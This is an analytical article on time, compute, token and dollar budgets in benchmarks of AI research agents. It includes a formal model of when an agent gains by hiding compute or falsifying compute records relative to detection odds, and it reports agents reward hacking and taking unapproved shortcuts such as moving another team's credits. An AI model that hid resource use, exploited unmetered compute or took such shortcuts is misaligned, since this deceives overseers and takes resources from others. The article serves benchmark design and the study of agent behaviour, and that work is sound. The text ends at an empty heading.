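# Budget-capped and compute-normalized scoring in AI research benchmarks and training environments

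## Time and compute budgets in tests of AI research ability

In tests of AI research ability, a language model gets a machine learning problem and a computer to work on, and is scored on what it produces. Most tests also limit the model's time and hardware, and some adjust the score for how much it used. These limits matter more than in an ordinary exam because more computation lets an agent train its models for longer or try more ideas, which usually improves its results whether or not it is better at research.

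Tests of AI research ability evaluate a research agent, a language model that uses tools to design and run machine-learning experiments. A scaffold is the software that lets the model call tools, keep notes and work for hours. In many tasks, the agent trains a second, much smaller model, called the target model. A grader, which can be a program or another language model, scores the agent's submission.

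### One run, step by step

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of one run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU), to make Google's small base model Gemma-3-4B better at HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Post-training is the stage of development that teaches a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow instructions reliably.

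The agent checked the clock, confirmed that it had an H100 and tested the original model, which solved none of 20 problems. It searched the web for training data, wrote a training script that filtered out the test problems, and started two passes over 203,178 examples. After 5 hours 43 minutes, a timeout killed the job at 38%, with an estimated nine hours to go. With 3 hours 57 minutes left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass, found a missing configuration file, and scored 28.7% on 150 problems. In the last hour it trained again, with 30,000 examples and two passes, and scored 37.3%. The whole run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes.

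The first training job would probably have finished with about five more hours, or with a second H100 from the start. The log does not show whether the bigger dataset would have produced a better model. The two later attempts are weak evidence that it would have, since the longer one solved about 56 of the 150 problems and the shorter one solved 43.

### PostTrainBench, RE-Bench and MLE-bench

PostTrainBench consists of 28 such jobs. Each pairs one of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with one of seven tests, which range from competition mathematics to health advice. The agent gets no starter code or data, but it has unrestricted internet access and can choose its own method. It may not train on the test questions, edit the evaluation script, or fine-tune any model except the one supplied. Another language model reads the agent's code afterwards, and a run that breaks the rules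 on data or models gets the untouched base model's score.

Rank and colleagues combine the tests into a single score by averaging each test over the four base models and then taking a weighted average across tests. Each test's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the scores of the developers' own instruction-tuned versions and those of the base models. On function calling (writing a correct call to a software tool), the gap is 83.5 points and the weight 0.075. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the gap is 27.5 points and the weight 0.227, so a point gained there counts three times as much. The base models score 7.5% overall, the best agent in the paper 23.2% and the instruction-tuned versions 51.1%. The developers had no ten-hour limit, and pipelines like theirs take thousands of GPU-hours, so the 51.1% is a useful reference point but doesn't show what human engineers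 could do with one H100 and ten hours.

RE-Bench, published in 2024 by the research organization METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), compares AI agents with human experts working under the same conditions. It has seven environments, each a self-contained research-engineering problem with one to six H100 GPUs, and the human experts worked on them for eight hours. Some environments call for a faster program, others for a lower loss (a model's error on its training objective) or a higher win rate, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview with METR's Neev Parikh.

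The human experts were told to get the highest score they could in the time allowed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used RE-Bench and other tasks to estimate how long a task AI systems can handle. For most of the other tasks, it fixed the goal and timed the people who reached it, but for RE-Bench it fixed the time and required agents to reach the average score of human runs lasting seven to nine hours.

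*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) usually gives agents 24 hours and one A10, a smaller Nvidia GPU, for each of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. It measures how often their results would have won a medal on the human leaderboard. The people on those leaderboards often had weeks or months.

### Compute as a means to a score

Agents tend to score higher on tasks like these when they have more compute. They can use it to train the target model for longer, or to run more experiments before choosing one. They can also repeat the whole task and keep the best result. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of the MLE-bench competitions with one attempt at each and 34.1% with eight. But an agent may not use the extra compute. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second GPU, they found no sign in the logs they read that the model had tried to use it.

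If compute raises the score, an agent that aims at the score has a reason to get more compute, even though nobody asked it to. Seeking resources as a means to some other goal is called instrumental resource acquisition. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro illustrated it in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot's algorithms need processing power, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so a robot that reasons well about its goal will try to acquire both, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks.

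The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these help with a wide range of final goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) counts acquiring resources among these intermediate goals. Even an agent with a modest final goal could seek more resources. If its goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could make them and then use further resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it gave up nothing to get the resources and no other action served its goal better. Whether an agent seeks resources therefore depends largely on what it must give up to get them, and Bostrom allows that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find it not worth the effort.

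Omohundro's less-discussed conclusion from the same premises is that an agent also gains by making better use of the resources it already has, for instance by improving its search algorithm. Benchmark designers want to reward this, since finding more efficient methods is a large part of research skill. A budget is, in effect, an attempt to allow such improvements while preventing an agent from gaining by acquiring more resources.

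Philosophers dispute how general the instrumental convergence thesis is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with random desires would choose. In Gallow's models, the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but it is no more likely than not to seek resources. One objection is that these models include no actions that put the agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. The dispute matters less for research benchmarks than for speculation about superintelligence, because the goal in a benchmark is a score rather than a random draw, and the agent can often see that more GPU time would raise it. The larger uncertainties are whether present agents pursue the score as single-mindedly as the argument assumes, and how easily they could get more compute.

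### Why designers set budgets

Benchmark designers mostly set limits for other reasons, such as comparing agents fairly with people. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research, had its human participants fill in timesheets as they worked part-time over four weeks. It counted an experiment left running overnight as working time, as it would be for an agent. The designers could then compare people and agents after equal numbers of hours. The agent led at first and the people moved ahead after 24 hours, so without these records the result would have depended on when someone checked.

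Even when humans and AI agents both get eight hours, the comparison can depend heavily on which people are chosen. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code.

Cost is probably the strongest reason for time limits in practice, because without one nobody could say in advance what a test would cost. At $2.50 to $3 an hour for an H100, one PostTrainBench job costs up to about $30 and the set of 28 up to about $840, before any charge for the agent's own model. Even at that price, Rank and colleagues ran only the leading agents three times and most of the others once. A single pass through MLE-bench takes 24 × 75 = 1,800 GPU-hours, and o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write).

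Budgets also help other people repeat a test. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) said that several earlier benchmarks had no strict time budget, and built seven tasks with limits of 40 to 120 minutes on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. A watchdog program ends each run at the limit, with 30 seconds of grace. The limits are in wall-clock time (elapsed real time), and a faster GPU allows far more training in the same hour, so a time limit is reproducible only if the hardware is specified.

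Safety is the reason designers give least often for setting a budget. If the rules fix how much compute a run may use, an agent should gain nothing by acquiring more, and the chess robot would have no reason to break into computers. A limit also bounds how much an agent can do before somebody looks at the result. Rank and colleagues discuss rule-breaking agents at length, but they defend their limit of ten hours on one GPU only as practical for large-scale evaluation.

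### Caps, normalized scores and training environments

The limits described so far are budget caps. A cap limits how much of a resource (hours, GPU-hours, tokens, dollars or steps) a run may use, but usage within the cap doesn't affect the score. A compute-normalized score adjusts the result for the resources used. It can be points per GPU-hour, a score minus a penalty for compute, or the time needed to reach a target. Suppose one agent scores 60 points with eight GPU-hours and another scores 50 with two. The first agent ranks higher under a cap of eight GPU-hours, but the second ranks higher on points per GPU-hour, with 25 against 7.5.

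A cap binds when the agent would score higher if it had more of the resource. The score gained from one more unit is what economists call the resource's shadow price, and it is zero when the cap does not bind. In the run described at the start, the ten-hour cap very likely bound once the training job needed nine more hours and the timer showed four. It probably did not bind for the agents that gave up on PostTrainBench after two or three hours.

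A budget seldom covers every resource that a run consumes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists loop iterations, tool calls, tokens and wall-clock time as separate components of a run's length, and a run can be long in one and short in another. The resources that a budget counts are metered, and the rest are unmetered. PostTrainBench meters hours on one H100 but doesn't limit the tokens used by the agent's own model. These tokens cost under $35 for some agents and about $910 for another, and the benchmark doesn't adjust scores for the difference.

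This gap between what a run uses and what the budget counts makes budget gaming possible. Budget gaming means raising a score by making recorded resource use lower than actual use, or by using unmetered resources against the rules. It is one kind of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Rank and colleagues found agents engaging in several kinds of reward hacking, including using an access key for a purpose the instructions forbade.

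A loophole in a benchmark's budget can make the score wrong, but in a training environment the same loophole can also teach the agent to exploit it, because reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high score more likely next time. Developers may use very similar tasks for training and testing while keeping the two sets separate. For example, *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to use the command line, reports results on three sets of tasks, none of which supplied training tasks.

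There is little direct evidence on whether such training makes models more inclined to seek resources. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its post-training, using 76 written scenarios on topics such as evading shutdown, hacking and running copies of itself. The share of answers with instrumental reasoning was 25.0% after the first stage, in which the model learned from examples. It rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. A second judging model agreed with the first on 88% of answers at the end of training but only 55% at the peak, so the fall is better established than the rise. The study recorded only what the model wrote and gave it no real compute to take.

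It is unclear how a budget affects an agent that would do better with more compute. The budget may remove the agent's reason to acquire more, because the extra compute would no longer count towards anything. Or the agent may still have a reason to acquire more, along with an incentive to manipulate the clock, the record of GPU-hours or the rules about what counts as use. The answer could well differ between a cap and a compute-normalized score, and between testing and training.

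## What a budget does to the incentive to acquire compute

Whether an agent gains from more compute depends on the scoring rule. Let c be the GPU-hours a run uses, m the GPU-hours recorded, and f(c) the score that c hours produce. Assume for now that f rises with c, though each hour adds less than the one before, and that the agent cares only about its final score. If the metering is perfect, m = c. If it misses some usage, the agent can also use h unrecorded hours, so c = m + h.

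### Four scoring rules

With no limit on compute, an agent that uses c hours scores f(c). Every extra hour is worth having, and the agent has no reason to hide its compute use because the recorded amount doesn't affect its score.

Under a cap of B hours, a run also scores f(c), but only if m ≤ B. With perfect metering, the agent uses B hours and gains nothing from another hour, even if someone offers it a second GPU for free. Similarly, Bostrom notes that information has no value in formal models if it will never affect a decision.

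If some compute goes unrecorded, extra hours can raise the score again. An agent that records B hours but uses h more scores f(B + h). The first unrecorded hour raises the score by the shadow price, which is the slope of f at B, just as it would with no cap. Later hours add less as returns diminish. The cap therefore makes recorded compute beyond B worthless but leaves extra compute as useful as before, so an agent that wants the extra points can get them only from unrecorded compute.

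A per-hour penalty subtracts p points for each recorded hour, so the score is f(c) − p·m. An honest agent continues until the next hour would add less than p points to f(c). Hiding an hour raises the score by p points, whether it is the first hour of the run or the last.

A ratio gives f(c)/m. Here a smaller m always raises the score, however little compute the run used.

### A worked example

On the made-up curve f(c) = 10·log₂(1 + c), where c is hours of compute, zero hours score 0, one hour scores 10 and three hours score 20. With a cap of ten hours, an honest run that uses all ten scores 34.59, and one hidden hour raises this to 35.85, a gain of 1.26. A larger cap weakens the incentive to use hidden compute but doesn't remove it. The first hidden hour adds 5.85 points at a cap of one hour and 0.14 at a cap of 100 hours.

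With a penalty of 1.31 points per hour, an honest agent uses the same ten hours, because 1.31 is the slope of the curve at that point. The agent's score is then 34.6 − 13.1 = 21.5.

At ten hours the ratio is 3.46 points per hour. An agent that runs for ten hours but records only five doubles it to 6.92. If the agent records its time accurately, the ratio is 10 after one hour and 13.8 after six minutes, and it approaches 14.4 as the run gets shorter. The best honest strategy is therefore to stop almost immediately, unless the designer also requires a minimum score.

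| Rule | Best honest use | Gain from an eleventh hour, on the record | Gain from hiding one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | As much as possible | 1.26 | 0 |
| Cap of 10 hours | 10 hours | 0 | 1.26 |
| Price of 1.31 per hour | 10 hours | −0.06 | 1.31 |
| Ratio | Almost none | −0.20 | 0.38 |

The last two columns start from a run that uses and records ten hours. Under the cap, the agent uses the hidden hour in addition to those ten, while under the price and the ratio it hides one of the ten. The figures for the ratio are in points per hour, so only their signs can be compared directly with the other figures.

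Under a cap, falsifying the compute record gains an agent nothing unless it then uses extra compute. With a ratio score, however, removing an hour from the record raises the score by 0.38, while secretly running an extra hour raises it by only 0.13, so most of the incentive is to falsify the record.

The scoring rules also differ when extra compute stops helping. Suppose the score stops rising after five hours. A ten-hour cap then no longer binds, so the agent gains nothing by underreporting its compute. With a penalty of 1.31 points per hour, hiding all five hours would still save 6.6 points, and under a ratio of score to compute, halving the recorded hours would still double the result. A cap rewards underreporting only when it binds, while a penalty or a ratio rewards it at every level of use. Many agents leave much of their budget unused, which is an argument for caps.

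One advantage of a price over a cap is that an agent with a good use for more compute doesn't have to hide it. Suppose an agent has an idea that doubles the points it gets from any amount of compute. At a price of 1.31, it would openly use 21 hours instead of ten. Under the cap, it must stop at ten, and the value of one hidden hour doubles to 2.51. Agents with the best use for more compute therefore have the strongest reason to cheat under a cap.

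### The chance of detection

Suppose the organizers detect hidden use with probability q and give those runs zero. Under a cap, hiding h hours raises the expected score only if (1 − q)·f(B + h) > f(B), or equivalently q < 1 − f(B)/f(B + h). In the example, hiding one hour is worthwhile only if q is below 3.5%. Hiding 100 hours would raise the score of an undetected run to 67.9, so it is worthwhile whenever q is below 49%.

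Even fairly weak checks can deter small violations if the agent knows about them. Large violations are harder to deter. If the chance of detection doesn't depend on the amount hidden, an agent that hides any compute does best by hiding as much as it can. Checks work better when each hidden hour of compute makes detection more likely, but the chance per hour still has to be high enough. For example, if each hidden hour carries an independent 1% risk of detection, the agent does best by hiding about 18 hours, and the organizers catch it about one time in six.

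The price and ratio rules need stricter checks than the cap. In a ten-hour run, concealing one hour is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 5.8% under the price rule or below 10% under the ratio rule. Under the cap, the threshold for one hidden hour is 3.5%.

The incentive to break the rules also depends on the score a run receives if it is caught. On PostTrainBench, that is the base model's score rather than zero. Suppose a run would score 23.2 without a violation, the base model scores 7.5, and a violation would add one point. The violation raises the run's expected score only if the chance of detection is below 6.0%. With a penalty score of zero, that threshold would fall to 4.1%.

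This analysis treats q as a single number, but an agent may be able to choose among ways of hiding compute, some harder to detect than others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) raises this problem for training, where negative feedback on the power-seeking that developers observe could reward a model for seeking power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely. Similarly, penalizing one kind of hidden compute may only lead the agent to switch to another kind with a lower q.

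### More than one resource, uncertain returns and repeated runs

Real runs use many resources besides GPU-hours. Omohundro argues that a rational system will divide its resources so that one more unit adds the same amount wherever it goes, and calls this the resource balance principle. A cap on one resource prevents that balance. The agent can't buy more GPU-hours, so it will use more of whatever can replace them until using more is no longer worthwhile. If two hours on an unmetered processor do the work of one GPU-hour, each unmetered hour is worth about 0.64 points in the example. The agent can use that processor without falsifying anything, and possibly without breaking a rule.

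The smooth curve is also a simplification. In the PostTrainBench run described earlier, the first training job needed about five hours more than the agent had. One extra hour would have helped that job little, but five could have helped a lot. Suppose a run scores 28 with less than 15 hours and 50 with 15 or more. With a cap of ten, the first four hidden hours add nothing and the fifth adds 22 points. Hiding five hours then raises the expected score if the chance of detection is below 44%. A designer who estimated the shadow price from one extra hour would conclude that the cap didn't bind.

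Agents usually have to guess whether more compute would help them. If an agent wrongly believes that another hour would improve its result, a cap can give it an incentive to acquire compute even when the cap isn't limiting its performance. An agent that wrongly believes more compute wouldn't help lacks this incentive, even when the cap is holding it back.

Repeated runs can make checks much more effective. Suppose an agent has ten runs to do and loses the scores from all of them if the organizers catch it in the first. Hiding one hour in that run now raises its expected total score only if the chance of detection is below 0.36%, and hiding 100 hours only if it is below 8.8%. This works only if the agent cares about the later runs. *Redwood Research's Fitness-Seekers* describes several idealized motivations that training might produce, including that of an AI that chooses whatever leads to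 higher reward in the current training episode. The threat of losing later scores would not deter such an AI, so its thresholds would stay at 3.5% and 49%.

Repeated runs can also make it easier to hide compute use. If files survive from one run to the next, an agent can do work in a run with hours to spare and use the results in a later run that is short of hours. A meter that resets with each run would not count that work against the later run's budget.

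### Theories of resource acquisition

The general argument that agents will seek resources has the same structure as the four rules. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, with an agent that allocates resources among them and always picks the best strategy available. Extra resources only add to the agent's options, so they never make it worse off, and they have positive value if its best strategy includes an action that requires them. That condition is close to the definition of a binding cap.

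The agent in this model can also take resources from a region whose state it doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that its outcome will be at least as good if it does so without permanently using up resources it needs elsewhere. On a shared computer cluster, another user's idle GPU could be such a region. The result changes only if the agent's goal includes a reason to leave the GPU alone. Budgets are meant to supply that reason. With a price or a ratio, using more recorded compute for the same result lowers the score, so the assumption that extra resources never hurt no longer holds. With a cap, recorded compute beyond the limit is useless. The assumption still holds for compute that nobody records.

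*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what agents with many different goals would have in common. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one. It defines the power of a state s as ((1 − γ)/γ)·E[V*(s) − R(s)], where V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, γ is the weight on future rewards, and E is an average over possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can instead stay there or move to a second state that it can never leave, the first state's power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

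Turner and colleagues compare two actions by shuffling which states carry which rewards. They prove that if the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after the other, then under certain conditions the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as the second. Agents that always act optimally therefore tend to keep their options open and avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and only when the agents give future rewards almost full weight. They also point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of random ones.

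The theorems about random goals describe what happens for most reward functions, but a benchmark designer chooses a particular one. A perfectly metered cap is a deliberate exception to that pattern, because the extra options that more compute would open don't add to the score. If the score does rise with compute, an agent might want more for that reason alone.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. In Tarsney's model, power is useful for most goals, but we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. This is less of an obstacle in a benchmark, where the goal is known. Suppose an agent with ten hours on one GPU could spend the first hour getting access to a second. It would then have 18 GPU-hours to use instead of ten, and on the example curve it would score 42.5 instead of 34.6.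 Tarsney also assumes that agents maximize expected utility, but is skeptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimized agent must do so.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets that assumption aside and questions a different step. He separates the claim that certain resources would help many agents reach their goals from the claim that many agents would actually pursue those resources, which Bostrom's thesis joins together. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Similarly, the value of 1.26 for a hidden hour shows that the hour would help, but an agent that also cares about following instructions might still not take it.

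Thorstad also objects to counting goals. Suppose that instead of being shut down, an agent can permanently enter a large network of harmless states, such as ones where it counts sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favor entering it. If that prediction is sound, designers can easily make an agent harmless. But if the prediction fails because a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, then counting states is also weak evidence about shutdown. This is a good reason to be careful when predicting the behavior of agents with unknown goals. The objection is weaker against the four-rule model, which starts from a known score.

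Thorstad's case that real systems have such scruples is weaker. It rests partly on GPT-4o's answer that it would not infect all living humans with tumors to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of how it would act with a tight deadline and an idle GPU available. Tarsney adds that Thorstad and Gallow mainly argue that the case for power-seeking is unproven and don't try to show that it is false.

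### How far trained models fit the argument

Reinforcement learning could make a model want high scores, or it could instead give the model useful habits or a real interest in the task. These could lead to different behavior under a budget. A model that has learned to start the longest training job it can may keep doing so even when a cap makes the extra compute useless, while one that has learned to follow rules may leave hidden compute hours unused even if they would raise its score.

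In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on what they think a grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users or the developer preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style showed whose preference the model followed. They ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

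This suggests that models come to resemble the score-maximizing agent more closely as such training goes on. A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* also suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. But a model that follows a grader's taste in coding style, which has very little downside for it, may still not break an explicit rule on compute. The overall fall in OLMo-3's instrumental reasoning is also evidence against the trend, and Alparslan and colleagues found a similar fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%, in a preliminary test of a larger version.

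*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent can get a GPU job in before a deadline by using a higher-priority account that isn't assigned to it. Across 1,680 runs and eight versions of each task, the models took the shortcut 5.1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, while two Gemini models did in about 17% of their runs. Three tasks, including the budget task, accounted for 73 of the 86 shortcuts taken, and the other four, including the GPU task, accounted for the remaining 13.

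The models responded to incentives in the direction the four-rule model predicts. When the approved procedure could not succeed and only the shortcut would complete the task, use of the shortcut rose from 4 of 210 runs to 37. In versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it in about 8% of runs when it was useful and about 0.5% when it was not. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. This also fits the four-rule model, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the detection thresholds unchanged, but an agent that makes no such calculation could behave the same way.

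The response is much smaller than the model predicts. An agent that cared only about completing the task and saw little risk of detection would have taken the shortcut nearly every time the approved procedure was blocked. The language models declined it in 173 of 210 runs. In one blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

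Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then repeated the blocked versions of the three most affected tasks with the two Gemini models. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy and an approved way to report that the task was blocked each reduced this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, and most of the remaining cases came from the budget task. But the reminder did not make the shortcut less useful, so an agent that was only maximizing its score would have had little reason to change its behavior.

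## Choosing which resource to limit

A cap on one resource pushes agents to use more of the resources it leaves uncapped, and the choice of which resource to cap can also determine which agent wins. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested fifteen agents on scientific computing tasks, with up to an hour for each task. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes and finished with 67.1% to Astra's 63.1%, but it cost an estimated $7.90 per task, compared with $3.56 for Astra. A ten-minute limit would probably favor Astra, although an agent that knew it had only ten minutes might have worked differently.

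### Wall-clock time

A wall-clock limit counts all elapsed time, including the time an agent spends waiting for its own model to reply. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave ten open models 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds for each of four Kaggle competitions on tabular data. The limit covered reading the task, training, revising and writing the submission, but not scoring. An agent that overran by more than a small margin failed the run, even if it had already written a submission file.

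With so little time, the speed of the model's replies can greatly affect an agent's score. Suppose an agent with 240 seconds makes 40 calls to its model. If each reply takes five seconds, the agent has 40 seconds left for training, but if each takes two seconds, it has 160. The same model could therefore score quite differently on a faster server. Pinchuk used one provider for all ten models, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and had no record of the tokens they used. The instructions also changed with the time limit, so any gain from extra time is partly due to different advice. For example, the instructions for the longest limit steered agents towards XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data.

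Time limits work well when some actions take much longer than others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) limited runs to 5, 10 or 20 minutes instead of a number of actions, because a single action could be a quick file read or fine-tuning a whole model.

A wall-clock limit mainly leaves parallel hardware unrestricted. Huawei's *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a research agent that won medals in 70.2% of the MLE-bench competitions in 24 hours, against 65.3% for the best earlier result. Its developers compared systems by wall-clock time because hardware and the number of parallel jobs varied between them. Their agent could use two GPUs, and they estimated that with at most one GPU per task it would have won medals in 63.6% of competitions, below the earlier best. The second GPU could therefore account for the whole lead, although the estimate comes from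 records of the original runs and may be too low because an agent with one GPU would have planned differently.

Spending on the agent's own model also varied widely within the same 24 hours. On one competition, *ScienceFlow* spent $5.81 on model calls with GLM-5.1 and less than $0.10 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Fixing the hardware helps, but agents can still run several jobs at once. 1GC-7RC allows only one GPU but encourages parallel training, and GPT-5.5 often trained two to four small models side by side and combined them. On the image segmentation task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted a model that averaged its predictions over each image and two flipped copies. Official scoring happens after the time limit, so the extra passes made during scoring use none of the agent's time. Kampa and colleagues credit this averaging with the best result on the task.

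### GPU-hours

A GPU-hour limit applies to the hours multiplied by the number of GPUs, so an agent running two GPUs reaches it in half the time. The agent in *ScienceFlow* could use up to 48 GPU-hours per competition, while a one-GPU system could use 24. As with a time limit, the rules have to specify the type of GPU.

Designers who limit GPU hours also have to define what counts as use. A meter can count all the hours an agent holds a GPU, or only those in which the GPU is busy. In *ScienceFlow*, average GPU utilization was 27.5% in samples from 54 of the 75 competitions, so the two counts could differ by a factor of three or four. Time an agent spends thinking while its GPU sits idle uses up the budget only if the meter counts hours held.

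Under either definition, an agent can save GPU-hours by moving work to ordinary processors (CPUs). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites a research agent's code and keeps the versions that score better. When the researchers tested these agents on 22 MLE-bench competitions, they ran all the solutions on CPU-only machines, so a GPU-hour meter would have read zero.

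This kind of substitution is sometimes good research. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models tried to train a small language model to a set loss in as few training steps as possible, with eight H200 GPUs per run. Several tested ideas in small simulations before using the GPUs. DeepSeek V4 Pro compared four versions of an optimizer's update rule on a CPU and found that its first target was mathematically impossible. A GPU-hour limit rightly rewards saving GPU time this way, but it also rewards heavier use of the agent's own model, which usually runs on a provider's GPUs that the limit doesn't count.

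### Tokens

A token limit covers the text the agent's model reads and writes, but not the compute used to train the target model. A command of a few dozen tokens can start a ten-hour training job. An agent that is short of tokens will therefore tend to write one script that tries 50 settings, instead of examining each result before choosing the next setting.

Token limits favor models that use fewer tokens per task. On AI research and development tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), GPT-5.5 used an average of 3.2 million tokens per task and GLM used 29.4 million. A cap of ten million would not affect the average GPT-5.5 run but would stop the average GLM run about a third of the way through.

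A raw token count can mislead, because agents usually resend much of their history to the model with every call, and input tokens cost less than output tokens. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) weights input tokens by their price relative to output tokens. GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so each input token counts as about 0.17 of an output token. A call with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens then counts as about 4,300 tokens instead of 21,000.

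Even this weighting leaves out caching, where a provider keeps text it has recently processed and charges less to read it again. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents that built web applications. On a messaging app, Claude Opus 4.8 used 114 million tokens and cost $654 when the team divided the work by feature, but used 169 million tokens and cost only $191 when it divided the work by software layer. Differences between models were larger. With the work divided by feature, GPT-5.5 used 31 million tokens for $153, and DeepSeek V4 Flash used 474 million for $3. A token cap is therefore a fair limit mainly between agents that run on the same model.

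### Dollars

A single dollar limit can cover both tokens and hardware and let the agent trade one for the other. Srikanth and colleagues gave each agent a fixed sum to spend on tokens and on running its solutions, which lets an agent approach Omohundro's resource balance. By the end of a run on MLE-bench, the rewritten agents' prompts were about a seventh as long as the original agent's, which left more money for experiments.

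Dollar limits favor cheap models. Under the caps that Srikanth and colleagues used during development, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash matched or slightly outperformed more expensive models. They raised the cap from $5 to $20 per run when they later tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared five models on accounting tasks with caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50. Raising the cap helped most with expensive models such as Fable 5, which had very few tokens to use at the lower caps.

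The weakness of a dollar cap is that prices change. *APEX-Accounting* converts each cap into tokens at list prices, assuming that 90% of them will be input. At the GPT-5.4 mini prices above, $1 would buy about 890,000 tokens. If the provider halved its prices, $1 would buy about 1.8 million, and the model could score higher without having improved. Anyone repeating such a test later needs the price list and the token count as well as the dollar cap.

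Some costs have no market price. Huawei's team ran one model, openPangu, on its own machines and priced the usage at the company's public cloud rate. This came to $2.45 for a run, but would have been lower with a discount for cached text.

### Experiment steps

A step limit caps how many experiments an agent may run. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six research agents 100 steps on each of 18 machine-learning problems. One step is one run of the command that tests the agent's current code. Calls to the language model for ideas, notes or code edits don't count, so an agent can make any number of them between steps. Zou and colleagues chose this rule to avoid penalizing agents that deliberate more. To compare search strategies, they gave every agent the same model (GPT-5.4) and code editor.

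The benchmark records tokens and wall-clock time but doesn't cap them. Neither was significantly associated with final performance, so leaving them uncapped may have done little harm in this case. This is weaker evidence about a future agent designed to exploit unlimited thinking. The shorter prompts that helped under a dollar cap don't allow extra experiments here, since every agent gets 100 steps regardless of how many tokens or how much time each step takes.

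Steps can differ greatly in size. Zou and colleagues chose problems on which one test run finishes within 40 minutes on one GPU, so 100 steps could take as long as 67 hours, or far less. A crash uses up a step just as a full run does, which favors agents that check their code carefully first. An agent can also fit several experiments into one step. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, the agent used a command that normally repeats one training recipe eight times to test four settings twice each. No step limit applied there, but under a limit on the number of commands, the four experiments would have counted as one.

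The number of experiments is also a poor measure of research effort. Of the seven agents in 1GC-7RC, Qwen 3.6+ launched the most training scripts, up to 36 on a single task, and scored lowest overall, while Claude Opus 4.7 launched the fewest and scored highest.

### Time per training run

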